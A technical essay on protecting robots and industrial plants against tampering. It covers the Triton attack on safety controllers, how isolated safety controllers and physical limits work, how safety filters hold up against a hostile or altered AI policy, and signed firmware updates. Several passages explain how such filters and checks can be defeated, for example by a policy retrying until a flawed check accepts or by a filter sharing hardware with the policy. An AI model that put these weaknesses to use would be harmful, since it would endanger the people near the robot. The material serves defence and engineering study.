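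In Schneider's defence, Dragos rightly notes that a breach of a safety system's security does no harm as long as the system still fails safe. But after an intruder has changed the controller's program, its owner can no longer assume that it will. The fault check is also a weak defence against a more careful attacker. According to Peterson's *What Does The Attack on a Schneider Electric Triconex Safety System Mean* (2018), Schneider fixed the bug in Triton and got the malware to run in order to study it. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, saw no reason in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) to doubt that the attackers had fixed the bugs too. Peter Martin, a vice president at Schneider, told Automation World that "there is a problem", although people in the industry saw none because the system had stopped the malware.

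### Who was responsible and what they wanted

Suspicion first fell on Iran, because a group that security firms link to its government had probed the plant's networks. In October 2018, FireEye instead linked the intrusion to TsNIIKhM, a state research institute in Moscow. The firm had high confidence in the link but acknowledged having no specific evidence that the institute had written Triton. Earlier that year, Peterson had argued that a small, skilled team could have done the work and that a government would probably have tested its code better.

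The US government has since been more definite. In October 2020 the Treasury sanctioned TsNIIKhM, which it held responsible for building the malware. In June 2021 a grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, on charges of conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The government made the indictment public on 24 March 2022 and sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders a week later. The charges remain allegations, and Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* points out.

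Investigators have established that the attackers designed Triton for this type of safety controller, installed it and became able to change what the controller did, but have only inferred their motive. The indictment alleges that the attackers wanted to be able to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. According to Security Affairs, FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. The ARC analysts reasoned that anyone who only wanted a shutdown could have caused one more easily through the ordinary controls.

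In December 2017, Dragos was more cautious and considered a shutdown the more likely purpose of an attack on a safety system, because causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the process. Dragos had not seen the replacement logic that Triton was meant to load, and Peterson reported that investigators had not recovered it. Some people in the industry have suggested that the plant was a testing ground for attacks elsewhere.

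A deliberate shutdown looks like the weakest explanation, because the attackers kept working quietly after the June shutdown and deleted their tools when they realised in August that investigators had found them. It is harder to tell whether they planned to cause damage soon or wanted to keep the option for later. The difference matters little to a defender, since both plans required the ability to change the safety controllers.

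### Why independence matters

Suppose that once every ten years something goes wrong in a plant that would cause an accident unless the safety system acted. Engineers call such an event a demand. Suppose also that the safety system fails once in every 1,000 demands. The expected rate of accidents is then

0.1 demands per year × 0.001 failures per demand = 0.0001 accidents per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safety system is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. That may be roughly true of random faults. An intruder who can reach both systems can disable the safety system first and then create the demand. The probability of failure on that demand is close to 1.

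The table shows the effect of adding one successful attack every ten years. The attack rate is invented for the example.

| Situation | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| The intruder can create a demand but cannot reach the safety system | (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.001 = 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| The intruder can create a demand and disable the safety system | 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.1001 | About 10 years |

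With an isolated safety system, the attacks double the accident rate, but it remains very low. Without isolation, every successful attack causes an accident, and the safety system's reliability hardly affects the total accident rate.

The result holds even if attacks are rare. If an intruder defeated both systems only once in 1,000 years, the plant would still have an accident about every 900 years. Making the safety system ten times more reliable would extend that to about 990 years, so nearly all the money spent on better valves and sensors would be wasted. Nobody has good data on how often an attack like Triton will succeed, so it is better to remove the shared route than to guess how likely an attack through it is.

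An intruder who disables only the safety system does not directly cause an accident, because, as ICS-CERT notes, a degraded safety system will not make a correctly functioning process misbehave. But if nobody notices for a year, the plant in this example has about a one in ten chance of facing an ordinary demand on that system with no protection. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders were also in the ordinary control system, so they would not have had to wait for such a demand.

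### Isolation after Triton

After the attack, the FBI advised putting every safety system on its own isolated network. The workstation that programs the safety controllers should connect only to that network, and staff should scan any USB drive or disc before using it there. A workstation connected to both systems, like the one at Petro Rabigh, would break this rule.

Physical write protection still works if someone has broken into the workstation, because software cannot turn the key. The FBI recommends locked cabinets, a formal procedure for changing a key's position and regular audits of the keys. Operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode. Official advice in 2026 still included keeping controllers switched to "run".

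The key also has limits. Staff must turn it to "program" to make legitimate changes, and an intruder already on the workstation can wait for that moment. Turning it back prevents further programming but does not undo earlier changes. ICS-CERT added that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often as the process changes, and warned that none of the measures available in 2017 would stop the malware in all circumstances.

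Where other systems need readings from the safety system, the FBI recommends a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out but has no path back in. A firewall that permits only reading is more flexible, but its protection depends on its software and settings. Such settings went wrong at the Petro Rabigh boundary.

Schneider also fixed the vulnerability in a new version of the controller released in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use. Plants replace safety equipment slowly, so isolation has to protect controllers with known flaws for many years.

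### The case for integrated systems

Many engineers have good reasons to connect control and safety systems. Operators can see both on one screen, and the plant needs less wiring and fewer support staff. Sensors can serve both systems, and an engineer can change the safety logic without walking to a separate workstation. Dragos acknowledges these savings and notes that a completely separate safety network keeps potentially valuable readings from the ordinary controls. Integration had been growing more common for about a decade before Triton, and the international safety standards allowed the two systems to share a network.

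Peterson, an industrial security consultant, calls the trend a mistake. He argues that an intruder in the control system should not be able to reach the safety system from there, and points out that many of the vendors promoting integration sell both systems. The ARC analysts instead want each plant to choose its design based on how dangerous its process is and how much risk it will accept.

A one-way link keeps most of the benefits of integration, including the shared screen and the extra readings, because these only require reading the safety system's data. The danger comes from being able to change the system's program, and the link removes the route the attackers used to do that. The plant also loses remote programming, which Dragos considers a modest loss because safety logic should change much less often than ordinary control logic. The argument for separation is therefore much stronger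 where failure could cause an explosion or a toxic release. A plant that could lose only a batch of product might reasonably decide otherwise.

### Who can change a robot's safety controller

A robot's safety controller is the part that stops the machine or limits its force and speed. As with an industrial safety system, if someone who can change the AI can also change the safety controller, the two are not independent, however reliable the controller is.

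Two separate chips do not isolate the safety system if an intruder can change both through the same route. A maker may send new policy weights and new safety firmware in one update, approved with one key, so an intruder who controlled the update channel could change both. An intruder could do the same through an engineer's account that can publish both files, or through a laptop that a repair technician uses to program both computers. These arrangements are convenient for the same reasons as a shared workstation in a plant.

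The safety controller can also depend on the AI for information. Suppose it slows the robot whenever a person is near, but relies on the AI's vision model to detect people. An intruder could defeat the safety controller by altering that model, without touching the controller itself. A safety controller needs at least one source of information that the AI computer cannot change, such as its own laser scanner or joint sensors.

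Keeping the safety controller independent of the AI is even more valuable in a fleet. If each of 10,000 robots has an accident once in 10,000 years on average, the fleet has about one accident a year. But if the same update could alter both the AI and the safety controller in every robot, thousands of accidents could happen on one day.

The industrial measures carry over to robots with some changes.

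| Measure | Equivalent in a robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network and workstation | The AI computer and the ordinary update server have no way to program the safety controller | Makers need a second update process with different staff and keys |
| Physical write-protect switch | A switch inside a locked compartment blocks changes to the safety controller | Someone has to visit each robot to make a change |
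| Alarm in program mode | The robot cannot move by itself while the switch allows changes | Technicians need another way to test movement |
| One-way link | The safety controller reports its status but accepts no settings from the AI computer | Each new task has to fit within limits set in advance |

Robots are easier to protect than plants in one respect, because their owners can usually take them out of service to change the safety logic. A refinery may have to keep running during such changes, which is one reason a key can stay in the wrong position. At Petro Rabigh, a forgotten key had no visible effect on production. A robot's designer can wire the switch so that the robot has no power for movement while the safety controller accepts changes. If someone then forgot to turn the switch back, the robot would not work, and somebody would quickly notice.

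A more serious objection is that visits are slow and expensive. If a maker found a dangerous bug in the safety controllers of 10,000 household robots, and each repair took half an hour, technicians would need 5,000 hours plus travel time. Meanwhile the robots would either stay out of use or run with the bug. One compromise is to deliver the new safety firmware over the network but install it only after someone operates a switch on the robot. An intruder could then no longer change the whole fleet without anyone touching a robot, but could still trick owners into accepting a harmful file, so the robot would also have to check where the file came from. For robots strong enough to kill someone, a technician's visit seems worth the expense.

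A switch is also easier to reach on a robot than in a fenced plant, so the compartment needs a proper lock and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Keys, like passwords, should differ between robots so that one stolen key doesn't open them all.

To verify the separation, the owner or maker should give a tester full control of the robot's AI computer and every permission held by the people who update the AI. With the switch in its normal position, the tester should be unable to change the safety controller's firmware, program or limits, or to falsify all the information it uses to detect danger. When the tester moves the switch, the robot should lose power for movement and record the event. The maker should also be able to show that no single account, signing key or laptop can change both the AI and the safety controller. Service records should link every opening of the compartment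 to an approved job, and after each job the safety controller's program should match the approved copy.

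## Setting physical limits on a robot that its AI cannot change

An isolated safety controller protects people only if the limits it enforces would prevent injuries. Choosing those limits is harder for a robot than for a chemical plant, because a robot often has to move close to people to be useful, and some robots are not completely safe in any position. The limits should hold even if someone has replaced the robot's policy with one designed to do harm.

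### From the motor outward

The most dependable limit is to make the robot too weak to hurt anyone. If an arm is half a metre long and its shoulder motor can produce at most 25 newton-metres of torque, the hand can push with at most about 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, and no software can raise that figure. A designer can also limit the motor's current, because torque is roughly proportional to current. A current limit built into the power electronics is about as hard to alter as the motor, but one set in the motor controller's firmware is only as trustworthy as that firmware. Mechanical stops, which are solid blocks that a joint cannot turn past, keep an arm out of a space regardless of the commands it receives.

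A weak motor can still build up speed, and the force of an impact depends on the arm's speed as well as its mass. The next layer is therefore the safety controller, which monitors both speed and force. Engineers call this monitoring safety-rated if it meets a stated level of reliability.

A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a laser scanner detects someone in the robot's path. An emergency stop needs a person to notice the danger and press a button. Both are designed on the assumption that stopping is the safest thing to do.

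### A simple controller behind the learned one

When stopping the robot is not enough, a second controller can take over. In the Simplex architecture, the learned policy normally controls the robot while a monitor tracks the robot's distance from the edge of a safe region. When the robot nears the edge, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces the design to a 2001 publication by Sha and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the architecture because tests before deployment cannot cover everything a learned system will encounter.

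The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. If a robot moves at 2 m/s and the backup can brake at 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 metre to stop. A reaction time of a tenth of a second adds another 0.2 metres. A cautious designer makes the safe region small, but then the backup takes over often and the policy gets less done.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) eased this trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and working out the safe region for each as conditions changed. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by copying demonstrations.

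The backup should not share software with the policy. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every copy.

### The mathematics of one software limit

A safety filter corrects the policy's commands instead of taking over completely. Many recent filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows only actions for which

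dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall any further. A robot that starts safe stays safe, because h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If the policy's command would break the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does not.

Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, then h = *d* − 0.5. When the robot approaches a stationary person at speed *v*, h falls at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes *v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.5). If the person also walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot's allowed speed drops by that amount. The table uses α = 1 per second.

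| Distance | Highest approach speed, person standing still | Highest approach speed, person approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 m/s | Must reverse at 0.25 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Must reverse at 0.5 m/s |

If the policy commands the robot to drive at 1 m/s towards someone standing still, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1.5 metres away, then slows it smoothly. If the person is walking towards the robot and keeps going, and there is a wall behind the robot, no command satisfies the rule, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

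How large α can be depends on the brakes. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at α*v*, which is 1 m/s² when it starts to slow from 1 m/s. With α = 2, it could stay at full speed until it was 1 metre from the person, but would have to brake twice as hard. The limit also needs an extra margin for delays, because a robot that moves at 1 m/s and acts on readings 0.2 seconds old is 0.2 metres closer to the person than it calculates.

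### What filters have achieved on learned policies

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its filter, AEGIS, as the first to apply control barrier functions to a vision-language-action model, which acts on images and written instructions. A separate AI model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, and the filter keeps an ellipsoid around the gripper from overlapping one around the obstacle. The paper also introduces SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 32 scenes, each run 50 times.

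Later filters cover more of the robot. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object in its grip, using a map of the free space around them. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks a moving obstacle.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. Their filter slows or stops the robot along its planned path but never steers it off that path. It first checks every position a nearby person could reach in the time available. They tested it on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth.

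| Test | Runs without a collision or safety violation, unfiltered → filtered | Task success, unfiltered → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated arm | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated arm | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulated arm, mostly moving obstacles | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal, physical arm, 16 runs each way | 5 → 13 runs | 13 → 11 runs |
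| Römer and colleagues, physical arm near people | 0% → 100% | 79% → 80% |

The rows define collisions differently, so they can't be ranked against each other. In most of them, the filter reduced task success only slightly on average, and sometimes it improved it, because a robot that knocks things over will often fail at its task too.

The averages don't show that success fell on some kinds of tasks. On long tasks, AEGIS reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%. In one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced it from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept making the robot reach for things the filter would not let it touch. When they reran AEGIS under their own scoring, it avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs and completed 68.1% of tasks. Their filter was much safer, but its completion rate was about 13 percentage points lower.

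A filter can cause a robot to fail its task by pushing it into positions that were not in the policy's training data. In Römer and colleagues' block-sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of runs with their braking method and 43% with a control barrier function. A policy can usually continue after a pause, but it may not be able to continue from an unfamiliar arm position.

Most remaining collisions came from incomplete or wrong information about the scene. Hu and colleagues blame misidentified obstacles, poor position estimates and parts of the arm that their filter did not cover. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object the robot was holding out of the calculation, the share of collision-free runs fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

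### Whether a filter holds against a hostile policy

These experiments used policies built to do their tasks, but after sabotage the filter may have to check commands from a policy altered to cause harm. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved that a safety check can keep its guarantee even if an adversary replaces the policy while the robot is running. The proof requires strict conditions: the policy must have no route to the motors except through the check, a certified backup must be ready whenever the check rejects a command, and the check must be sound for every action it might allow, including ones an unaltered policy would never choose.

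The last condition rules out a common shortcut. Suppose a check looks at one proposed action at a time and wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous ones, and a policy can keep proposing actions until one is accepted. If the errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten dangerous proposals, and 92% after fifty. Many planners retry this way in normal operation.

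Some published filters would also fail the other conditions. When Agarwal's filter can find no safe command, it lets the policy's original command through, so an altered policy might defeat it just by bringing the robot into such a situation. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates obstacles using the policy's attention, a record of which parts of the image influence its actions. That saves computing, but anyone who changed the policy's weights might also keep the filter from detecting obstacles. Agarwal ran the filter and the policy on the same laptop processor, where an intruder could bypass the filter. These designs are reasonable for preventing accidents, but protection against tampering requires separate hardware.

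### What the standards require

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and one for the complete installation. It relies on ISO 13849, which grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e by how rarely they may fail dangerously. PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The previous edition required all safety functions to meet PL d and to keep working after any single fault. The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

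| Function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous functions of the machine | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the protective device covers | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot at or below 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

All three are mandatory. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Very weak robots, called Class I, usually need only PL b. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025) gives the Class I thresholds as 10 kg, 50 newtons and 250 mm/s. Taczała, who works for the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, warns that even a Class I robot can be dangerous in the wrong application.

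Where people and robots share a space, designers can use speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before anyone can touch it, or power and force limiting, which allows only gentle contact. The standard distinguishes permitted contact that traps a body part from permitted contact that only pushes it aside. It sets pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges, and force limits, which matter for broad surfaces.

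The safe limit on a robot's kinetic energy varies enormously with the kind of contact. Römer and colleagues limited their robot to 0.265 joules for striking a free hand, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 5 kg, the speed at each energy limit *E* is √(2*E*/5), or about 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02 m/s. At the standard's reduced speed of 0.25 m/s, the same arm carries about 0.16 joules, which is within the limit for a free hand but 11 times the limit for a trapped hand and more than 150 times the limit for an eye.

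This edition adds cybersecurity requirements, which the foreword to the first part limits to cybersecurity that affects the robot's safety (ISO, 2025). According to Taczała, makers must assess the risk of an attack and take measures against any risk they find. These can include a login that protects the safety settings, changeable default passwords, encrypted communication and a way to disable unused network ports. Protecting the safety settings matters most here, because changing them can remove a limit without any change to the hardware.

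The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not apply to a robot in a home or a shop.

### The European rule on corruption

The EU's Machinery Regulation treats tampering as a safety problem. Under its rule on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Makers must identify the software and data the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed and collect evidence of changes to that software, whether legitimate or not.

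The rule leaves makers and standards bodies to define "adequately." It is also unclear whether a policy's weights count as safety-relevant. A maker could argue that they do not if independent hardware keeps the robot safe whatever the policy commands, but they clearly do if the AI detects people or decides when to stop. Makers therefore have a practical reason to keep safety functions out of the learned model.

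The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirmed in August 2026. In *Updated joint industry position on cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027 to match another EU law on digital products. The European trade union confederation objected that hazards from remote access were not new, according to IBF Solutions. A separate amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains.

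In September 2026 the EU recognised ISO 10218:2025 as a way to show compliance with the old Directive, not the Regulation. Buyers should therefore ask makers how they meet the Regulation's corruption rule.

### Robots that fall when they stop

A walking robot cannot brake and hold still without power, as an industrial arm usually can. If a 50 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases about 340 joules, more than a thousand times the limit for striking a free hand. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but it could still cause a serious injury.

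IEEE (2025), the engineering association, concluded that most existing robot standards are designed for machines that are fixed or stable on their own. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, according to ISO, and it does not cover robots in homes or public places. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is likely around 2028. Until then, as *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

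A better way to stop such a robot is to have a backup controller lower it to its knees before the power goes off. But kneeling requires working motors, joint sensors and balance software, and an intruder might have altered that software. A hardware timer can limit the damage by cutting the power after a fixed time, such as two seconds, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. The robot may then fall, but nobody can keep it powered by faking a signal that it is still kneeling.

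Keeping people at a distance from a robot protects them even if all its software fails. A robot 1.5 metres tall cannot fall onto someone who stands well beyond that distance, unless it is moving quickly or drops what it is carrying. A robot that lifts patients cannot keep its distance, so its designer has to use a lighter body, a wide wheeled base or a mechanism that holds the load without power. If none of these is possible, the robot is probably unsuitable for the job.

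### Vehicles that stop in the wrong place

A car that brakes to a halt is stable, but it may be blocking an ambulance or standing on a railway crossing. Most safety filters for vehicles would not detect the problem, because a stationary car can pass their main checks. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), they mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible.

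A vehicle therefore has to stop in a safe place. While everything is working, it can keep an up-to-date plan for reaching the nearest acceptable stopping place and store it where the main AI cannot change it. The backup controller then needs enough steering, braking and obstacle detection to follow the plan. This requires much more software than a simple stop, and every added part must also be protected. An immediate stop should remain the last resort if the backup also fails.

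### Harm within every limit

Speed and force limits do not account for what the robot is holding. A force of 50 newtons is a firm push when spread over 20 square centimetres of padding, but it produces 2,000 times the pressure when concentrated on one square millimetre of a blade. A robot can also spill boiling water slowly or hand someone the wrong medicine without breaking any limit on movement.

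The filter from Wilkinson and colleagues accounts for a held object's shape, which helps to prevent collisions, but shape does not distinguish a cup of water from a cup of acid. Researchers are developing filters that follow rules written in ordinary language, such as a rule about which objects to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports fewer collisions with such a filter, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filter worked from images. These filters are learned models, so their weights need the same protection as the policy's.

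Simpler measures are more dependable for a small set of tools. A knife can have a mount with an electronic tag, so that the safety controller applies a lower speed limit or a larger separation distance whenever the robot picks it up. A locked cabinet can keep medicines out of reach until a person releases the right one. These measures work well in a factory with ten tools but much less well in a kitchen, where almost anything can be dangerous. No general solution exists for a household robot that can pick up whatever it finds.

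### If someone alters the sensors or settings

In the earlier example, the wheeled robot had to stay 0.5 metres from a person. If its scanner overstated every distance by 0.6 metres, the robot would touch the person while still moving at 0.1 m/s and calculating a gap of 0.6 metres. If someone changed the 0.5-metre setting to zero, the filter would still work as designed but would let the robot move all the way to the person. In both cases, the robot's own records would show no violation.

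When Agarwal moved an obstacle just 50 millimetres from the position the filter had stored, the filter kept only 27.6% of its benefit. Wan and colleagues also proved that if a dangerous scene and a safe one look identical to the sensors, a check that permits useful work in the safe scene 90% of the time must also permit it in the dangerous scene at least 90% of the time. Better calculations cannot solve this, so the robot needs a different sensor that can tell the two scenes apart.

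The layers differ greatly in how much an intruder could change.

| Limit | What it depends on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motor or mechanical stop | The part itself | Replacing the part |
| Current limit in firmware | The motor controller's firmware | Altered firmware |
| Speed monitoring | Joint sensors, a stored limit and brakes | False speed readings or a changed limit |
| Separation monitoring | A scanner, a stored distance and brakes | False distances or a changed setting |
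| Barrier-function filter | An accurate picture of the scene and correct software | Any of these changes, or an obstacle it fails to recognise |
| Simplex backup | Knowledge of the robot's state and a working second controller | False readings or an altered backup |

The more capable limits are also easier to undermine. A designer should therefore set the mechanical and electrical limits as if the software layers had failed, and let the robot work faster only when the software layers are working. For example, the robot could be limited to 250 mm/s unless two different kinds of sensor both indicate that nobody is near. It would then slow down if a sensor were blocked or stopped sending a signal. Stored limits should be kept in the safety controller, where the physical switch that protects the controller's program also protects them.

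To show that the limits work, the owner or maker should have a tester replace the policy with a program that commands the fastest and strongest movements the robot will accept. The tester should use dummies and force sensors to confirm that speed, contact force and stopping distance stay within the written limits, even with the heaviest load. The tester should then cover, disconnect and freeze each safety sensor, and the robot should slow or stop every time. For a robot that balances, the tester should cut the power in each working posture and measure how far it falls. The file should also list every tool the robot may hold, the limit that applies to it, and why that limit is low enough.

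## Checking firmware and updates before a robot accepts them

Speed monitoring and limits on electrical current work only as long as nobody replaces the firmware that runs them. On 29 December 2025, the day a turbine stopped at the smaller Polish heat and power plant, the same wave of attacks hit at least 30 of the country's wind and solar farms. There, the attackers mainly targeted remote terminal units (RTUs), the controllers that let a grid operator monitor and control an unstaffed site.

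At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to the RTUs with factory credentials and loaded corrupted firmware, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The RTUs accepted it, then kept restarting and were unusable. Grid operators could no longer control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped.

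A digital signature is a cryptographic proof that a file came from the holder of a key and has not changed since. Hitachi, which made these RTUs, had added a signature check for new firmware in version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on. Three of the four firmware versions at the farms were too old to include the check, and nobody had switched it on in the fourth. Even with the check on, a known flaw could have let an intruder bypass it. Hitachi fixed that flaw only in version 13.7.7, which was newer than anything at the farms.

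The check would have blocked only one of the attackers' routes. At farms with controllers from another manufacturer, the attackers used default credentials to delete the system's files. Where an operator's computer didn't have the usual password, they failed to get in and left the computer undamaged.

An RTU supervises equipment that can run without it, so the attack had little physical effect. But if a robot falls when its motors stop, a firmware crash alone could hurt someone.

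### A key that every robot shares

Unitree's robots can also accept altered firmware, in their case because an outsider can recover the key that encrypts the company's update packages, alter a package and encrypt it again. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* states that the flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026.

According to the entry, when the flaw became public, nobody had published a way to get an altered package onto a robot without its owner's knowledge. An attacker would have needed another method, such as gaining access to the robot itself or tricking the owner into installing the file.

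Austin Hackers Anonymous, which published the advisory behind the NVD entry, recommended replacing the shared key with signatures. It had not told Unitree about the flaw before publishing, because of what it described as past hostility to such reports. The lack of warning may have delayed a fix, and owners could do little about the flaw themselves.

Encryption with a shared key cannot show who made an update, because the same key encrypts and decrypts it. Anyone who can decrypt an update can also make one. With a signature, the maker signs the update with a private key, and the robot checks it with a related public key that cannot create new signatures. Someone who took a robot apart and read everything stored in it would still be unable to sign an update.

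### From the maker's computer to the robot

A sound update goes through these steps:

1. The maker builds the firmware and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file.
2. Authorised people sign a small description of the file, which contains its hash, size, version number and expiry date.
3. The robot downloads the description and checks the signatures against public keys it already holds.
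4. The robot compares the version with its own and the expiry date with its clock.
5. The robot downloads the firmware, computes the hash itself and compares the two.
6. The robot installs the firmware, restarts and checks the signature again before running it.

The whole process depends on the first public key, called the root key, because anyone who could replace it could make the robot accept files they had signed. The maker should therefore store this key in hardware that nobody can rewrite, such as one-time programmable memory inside the processor. The matching private key should be kept in a device that can sign files without revealing the key and that stays disconnected from any network.

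Step 6 is secure boot, a chain of checks that begins with code fixed in the chip. Without it, a person with access to the hardware could write new firmware directly into memory and avoid the update check. If any check fails, the robot should keep the motors unpowered and load a known good copy. Secure boot checks software only as it starts, so it cannot detect an intruder who changes a program in a running robot.

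Secure boot can also lock out the owner. Universities buy robots partly to run their own software on them, and some owners want to keep a robot working after its maker goes out of business. The maker can let owners add their own key, but only by using the physical switch that protects the safety controller. An intruder on the network could not add a key, and the safety controller would still accept only its own firmware.

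### Old updates and withheld updates

A signature stays valid even after the software it covers becomes unsafe. Suppose version 12 of a robot's firmware has a serious flaw and version 14 fixes it. An attacker can send version 12 to an updated robot without forging anything, because the maker signed it. To prevent this, the robot keeps a counter in protected memory that sets the oldest version it will accept.

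If version 14 makes the robot stumble, the counter prevents the owner from reinstalling version 13. One solution is to count security fixes separately from releases. If the latest fix first appeared in version 13, versions 13 and 14 carry the same security number, so the owner can switch between them but cannot return to version 12. If the fix first appeared in version 14, the maker would have to add it to the older code and release the result as version 15.

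An attacker who controls a robot's network connection can also hide updates from it by repeatedly sending an old but correctly signed message that no update exists. Expiry dates on these messages limit how long this can last. If each message is valid for seven days, the robot will detect a problem within seven days of the last genuine message.

It is harder to decide what the robot should do once the message has expired. If it stops working, an attacker can disable a whole fleet by blocking the fleet's connection for a week, but if it ignores the expiry date, the date has no purpose. The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, requires software to detect that it cannot update but leaves the response to the designer. A sensible choice is to keep working, alert the owner and refuse to install anything until the robot has a fresh message. A robot with a known dangerous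 flaw might also have to slow down or stay away from people.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these expiring messages the framework's most controversial part, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also require a server that keeps signing new messages and a robot with a clock an attacker cannot easily change. This effort may be hard to justify for a vacuum cleaner, but it is easier to justify for a strong robot, because a withheld fix could leave attackers with a known way to control it for months.

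### Dividing the power to sign

The Update Framework divides signing among four roles so that a thief who steals one key gains as little as possible.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that robots should accept for every role | Replace the other keys and take over the whole system |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Approve a harmful file, though delivering it would normally require the next two roles as well |
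| Snapshot | The current version of each list of files | Little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A frequent message that identifies the latest snapshot | Make an old snapshot look current |

An automated server can hold the timestamp key, because stealing it does limited harm, but the root keys should stay offline. The framework forbids automated, online keys for any role that robots ultimately rely on to decide which files to install. Commercial products already use this design. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, the documentation for one such platform, explains how a customer replaces a compromised root key by signing the new key with the current one.

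Uptane adapts the same ideas to cars and other ground vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two repositories: the Image repository holds every approved file with a signed description, and the Director repository specifies which files a particular vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer checks both and installs a file only if their information about it matches.

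The Director signs instructions on demand, so its keys must be online, where they are easier to steal. A thief with these keys could send a vehicle the wrong approved file but could not get a new harmful file past the main computer's check. The wrong approved file can still be dangerous, and Uptane warns about individually valid updates that do not work together, such as a new steering program with an old brake program. In a robot, a new policy might send commands in units that an older balance controller misinterprets. The signed description should therefore list the combinations the maker has tested.

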